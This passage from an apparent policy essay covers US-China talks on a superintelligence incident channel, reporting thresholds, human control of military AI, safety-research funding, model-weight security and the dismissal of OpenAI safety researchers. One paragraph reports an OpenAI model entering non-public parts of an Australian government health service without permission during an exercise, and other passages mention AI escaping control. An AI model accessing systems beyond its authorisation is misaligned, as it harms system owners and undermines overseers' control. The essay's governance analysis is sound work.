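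The difference may be only a matter of taste, since "super intelligence" (SI) is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general. But researchers normally use it for systems far more capable than people. If an ordinary chatbot helped someone attack a power grid, an official could argue that this was an AI incident, not an SI incident. The two governments could avoid that argument by writing down which systems they mean.

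Washington also limited what the talks could become. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That rules out an international inspectorate for now but leaves room for exchanging information, which is all that some of the most useful cold war arrangements did.

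Before the next round, officials on both sides gave some idea of what they wanted from it. Bessent expected the governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. On the Chinese side, people involved in the negotiations told a social media account linked to the state broadcaster that time had been short in September, so the details would have to wait until November. The account, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected three topics:

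- a shared way to classify risks, including what counts as a major one
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report
- a wider setting for the talks, in which China participates fully and more countries are heard.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. It adds that the United States had tightened limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. Five days later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the dialogue's next round as scheduled for November. The summit's clearest addition was a principle about military AI. Public accounts still lacked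 the details that the Chinese negotiators had postponed in September.

### What counts as an incident

The channel needs rules on what to report, who reports it, how fast, and how the other side should respond. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel either. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

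A recent case shows why it is hard to define a reportable incident. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service without permission. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. Unauthorized access to a foreign government's system sounds serious, but the harm was small and the country was not China. A narrow definition would exclude such cases, and both governments would learn little from near misses. A broad one could produce so many reports that officials stopped reading them.

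Nuclear history offers two models:

- **Possible war.** In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.
- **Effects abroad.** After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until Swedish technicians detected the radiation two days later. Within five months governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to report a nuclear accident likely to have significant effects in another country.

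The second approach suits AI better as a starting point. Each side could promise to report whenever an AI model from its territory acts outside its developer's control on computers in the other country. Such a report would give away little, because the affected government might discover the intrusion anyway, and it would come when a misunderstanding is most dangerous. Reporting the theft of a model would be more useful to the other side but much harder to agree on, because it would reveal to a rival that the model was circulating.

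A channel between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents can work no faster than the slower of the two countries' domestic reporting systems, because neither foreign ministry will usually be the first to know. In the United States, a company will have the facts, and its duty to report them depends on domestic law. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents require operators to report serious cases within hours, but they do not specifically cover AI systems that escape control.

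Losses at each step also compound. Suppose companies recognise 80 per cent of serious incidents and report half of those to their government. Suppose also that the government passes half of those reports to the other side, and that 80 per cent of its messages arrive in time to matter. The other side would then get a useful warning of 16 per cent of serious incidents (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). Better communications equipment would improve only the last of these four rates, the share of messages that arrive in time.

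A crisis line also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular low-stakes messages, such as a monthly test with a fictional incident, would build that habit and show whether both sides understood a report the same way. The agreement of September 2026 also provides for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The AI and military lines should be connected, because at first nobody may know whether an intrusion is an accident or an attack.

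Abiri points out that an alert comes only after something has gone wrong. On that view, the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is a modest step in that direction.

### Human control of military AI

The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, and then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

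The first version would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second would not cover small autonomous attacks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. In a Caixin headline about the same meeting, Xi tells Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, a broader aim that does not specifically mention armies.

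Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more weapons but is vaguer about what it forbids. The United States also concedes little, since Pentagon policy already calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

Nobody outside a command centre can see whether a person or a program chose a target, because the missile looks the same in flight. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limits on behaviour, but these work best when rivals can observe the behaviour, and here they mostly cannot. The understanding may still help if each side explains where its procedures require a human to approve an attack. Officers could compare these procedures without revealing software, and could at least question an account that made no sense.

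### Who pays for AI safety research

Philanthropists paid for much of the early work on AI safety outside companies. The largest funder has been Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, distributed about $34 million that year, most of it for work related to AI.

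Britain has funded AI safety more generously than most governments. Its AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control and had raised £27 million by February 2026. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had roughly $10 million a year.

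In February 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were planning about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly on data centres and other equipment for AI. The whole Alignment Project, at about $36 million, equals $1 for every $18,000 of that. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of the $650 billion buys buildings and chips that serve customers, while safety grants mainly buy people's time. It also leaves out companies' own safety research, which is hard to measure from outside. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of superintelligence 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune magazine reported that the team had never received that share.

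Scientists at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, in October 2023, wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. No public evidence shows that any large developer does. Auditors would need an agreed definition of safety spending to check, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is both safety research and product development.

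Dependence on a few donors made the nuclear field fragile when MacArthur stopped funding it, and AI safety has the further weakness that much of its money comes from AI companies' success. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic, and Moskovitz was also an early investor. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The OpenAI Foundation, which owned about a quarter of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring, committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" without a timetable. In March 2026 the foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year.

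These sums could transform a field whose funding has been in the tens of millions. But if AI share prices collapsed, donations would shrink just as companies were looking for costs to cut, and they might cut their safety teams. Researchers may also hesitate to criticise a company whose shares fund their salaries, even if nobody asks them to keep quiet. The nuclear foundations did not have this problem, because neither Carnegie's nor MacArthur's money came from missile sales.

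Companies influence outside research in other ways too. OpenAI and Microsoft have contributed to the Alignment Project, and independent evaluators need the companies' permission to study unreleased models. METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has used free access and computing credits, and developers could withdraw that access.

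A compulsory levy would fund safety research without depending on companies' goodwill. At 0.1 per cent of the four companies' planned capital spending, it would raise $650 million a year. A board with no company members could then divide the money among several grant-makers, so that one rejection would not end a project. Companies would object that they already pay for safety work and that a national levy would help foreign rivals, though the second objection is weak at such a low rate. The political obstacle is much larger, because the present American administration opposes most AI regulation.

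### What a threat-reduction programme for AI would buy

A version of CTR for AI might pay for three things:

- protecting the weights of advanced models from thieves
- testing capacity in countries that cannot examine the models they use
- safety methods that developers share with foreign competitors.

Participants at the September 2024 Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for states, companies and philanthropists to support global funds for independent research on safety and verification. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines which work rivals could share without giving each other new capabilities or secrets, and suggests that verification methods and shared protocols are the most suitable. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build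 AI skills and infrastructure, though this would mostly address access to the technology, not its dangers.

A government has a reason to want its rival's AI companies to secure their model weights, because securing only its own companies can leave most of the danger in place. Suppose five developers hold equally dangerous models and each has a 10 per cent chance per year of losing its weights to a thief. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, the chance of a theft somewhere falls only to 35 per cent. If all five do, it falls to about 5 per cent.

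But governments also spy on each other's AI companies, and a government that helped a rival improve its security would also shut out its own spies. A Chinese company, for its part, would distrust American security software, much as Pakistani officers distrusted American warhead locks. General standards are easier to share than equipment. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal a model and set out five levels of protection, and any company can use that advice without giving American engineers access to its facilities.

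The likeness to CTR fails in more basic ways:

- **No bankrupt seller.** In 1992 Russia could not pay its officers, so $400 million bought a great deal of cooperation. In February 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba announced plans to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years. The same $400 million would be less than 1 per cent of that.
- **No surplus stock.** Russia had thousands of missiles it could no longer maintain. Developers retire old models, but these are rarely the dangerous ones, and deleting a file proves nothing if someone has kept a copy.
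- **Nothing to guard.** Several Chinese companies, and some Western ones, publish the weights of leading models for anyone to download. No lock protects those.
- **Private owners.** The Pentagon could sign an agreement with a Russian ministry. Most of the relevant laboratories belong to companies that compete with one another as well as with foreign ones.

Safety methods can also strengthen a rival. Researchers developed the technique of training models on people's judgements of their answers partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it helped turn language models into popular products. Ding's theory also predicts that complex methods will spread only where specialists know each other well, but contacts between American and Chinese company staff are sensitive in both countries.

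The remaining options are smaller than CTR and would need little money. Governments could exchange questions that test AI models for dangerous abilities, descriptions of failures, and ways of detecting that an AI agent has escaped control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Sharing test questions requires some care, because a good test for knowledge of biological weapons partly reveals what a weapons maker needs to know. Rich countries could also pay for testing institutes in poorer ones, as CTR paid for diagnostic laboratories, but through a civilian agency so that the institutes do not look like foreign military outposts.

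### When staff talk to outside evaluators

Such exchanges rely on company employees who can explain their systems to outsiders. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found violations of its sensitive-information policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

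The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that gives an evaluator access still has secrets to protect, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful work. But managers can also use a reasonable-sounding rule to punish unwelcome candour. Without seeing the messages and the policies, an outsider cannot tell which happened, and colleagues deciding what to tell METR next time may not know either.

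The law gives safety staff at AI companies limited protection. California's 2025 act forbids retaliation against those who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, even evaluators the company has invited in.

Fear of dismissal could weaken oversight considerably. In the earlier example of 200 people who might report a violation, if that fear halved each person's chance of speaking up, the chance of at least one report would fall from 87 to 63 per cent.

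Governments dealt with a similar problem at missile plants by writing down in advance what inspectors could see and whom they could ask. A company and its evaluator could do the same before work begins. Their agreement should name the subjects staff may discuss without asking a manager, the few they may not discuss, and an outside arbiter to settle disputes within days. It should also bar the company from dismissing anyone over contact with the evaluator until the arbiter has reviewed the case. OpenAI might still have dismissed the three researchers under such terms, but someone with no stake in the company would have seen the evidence first.
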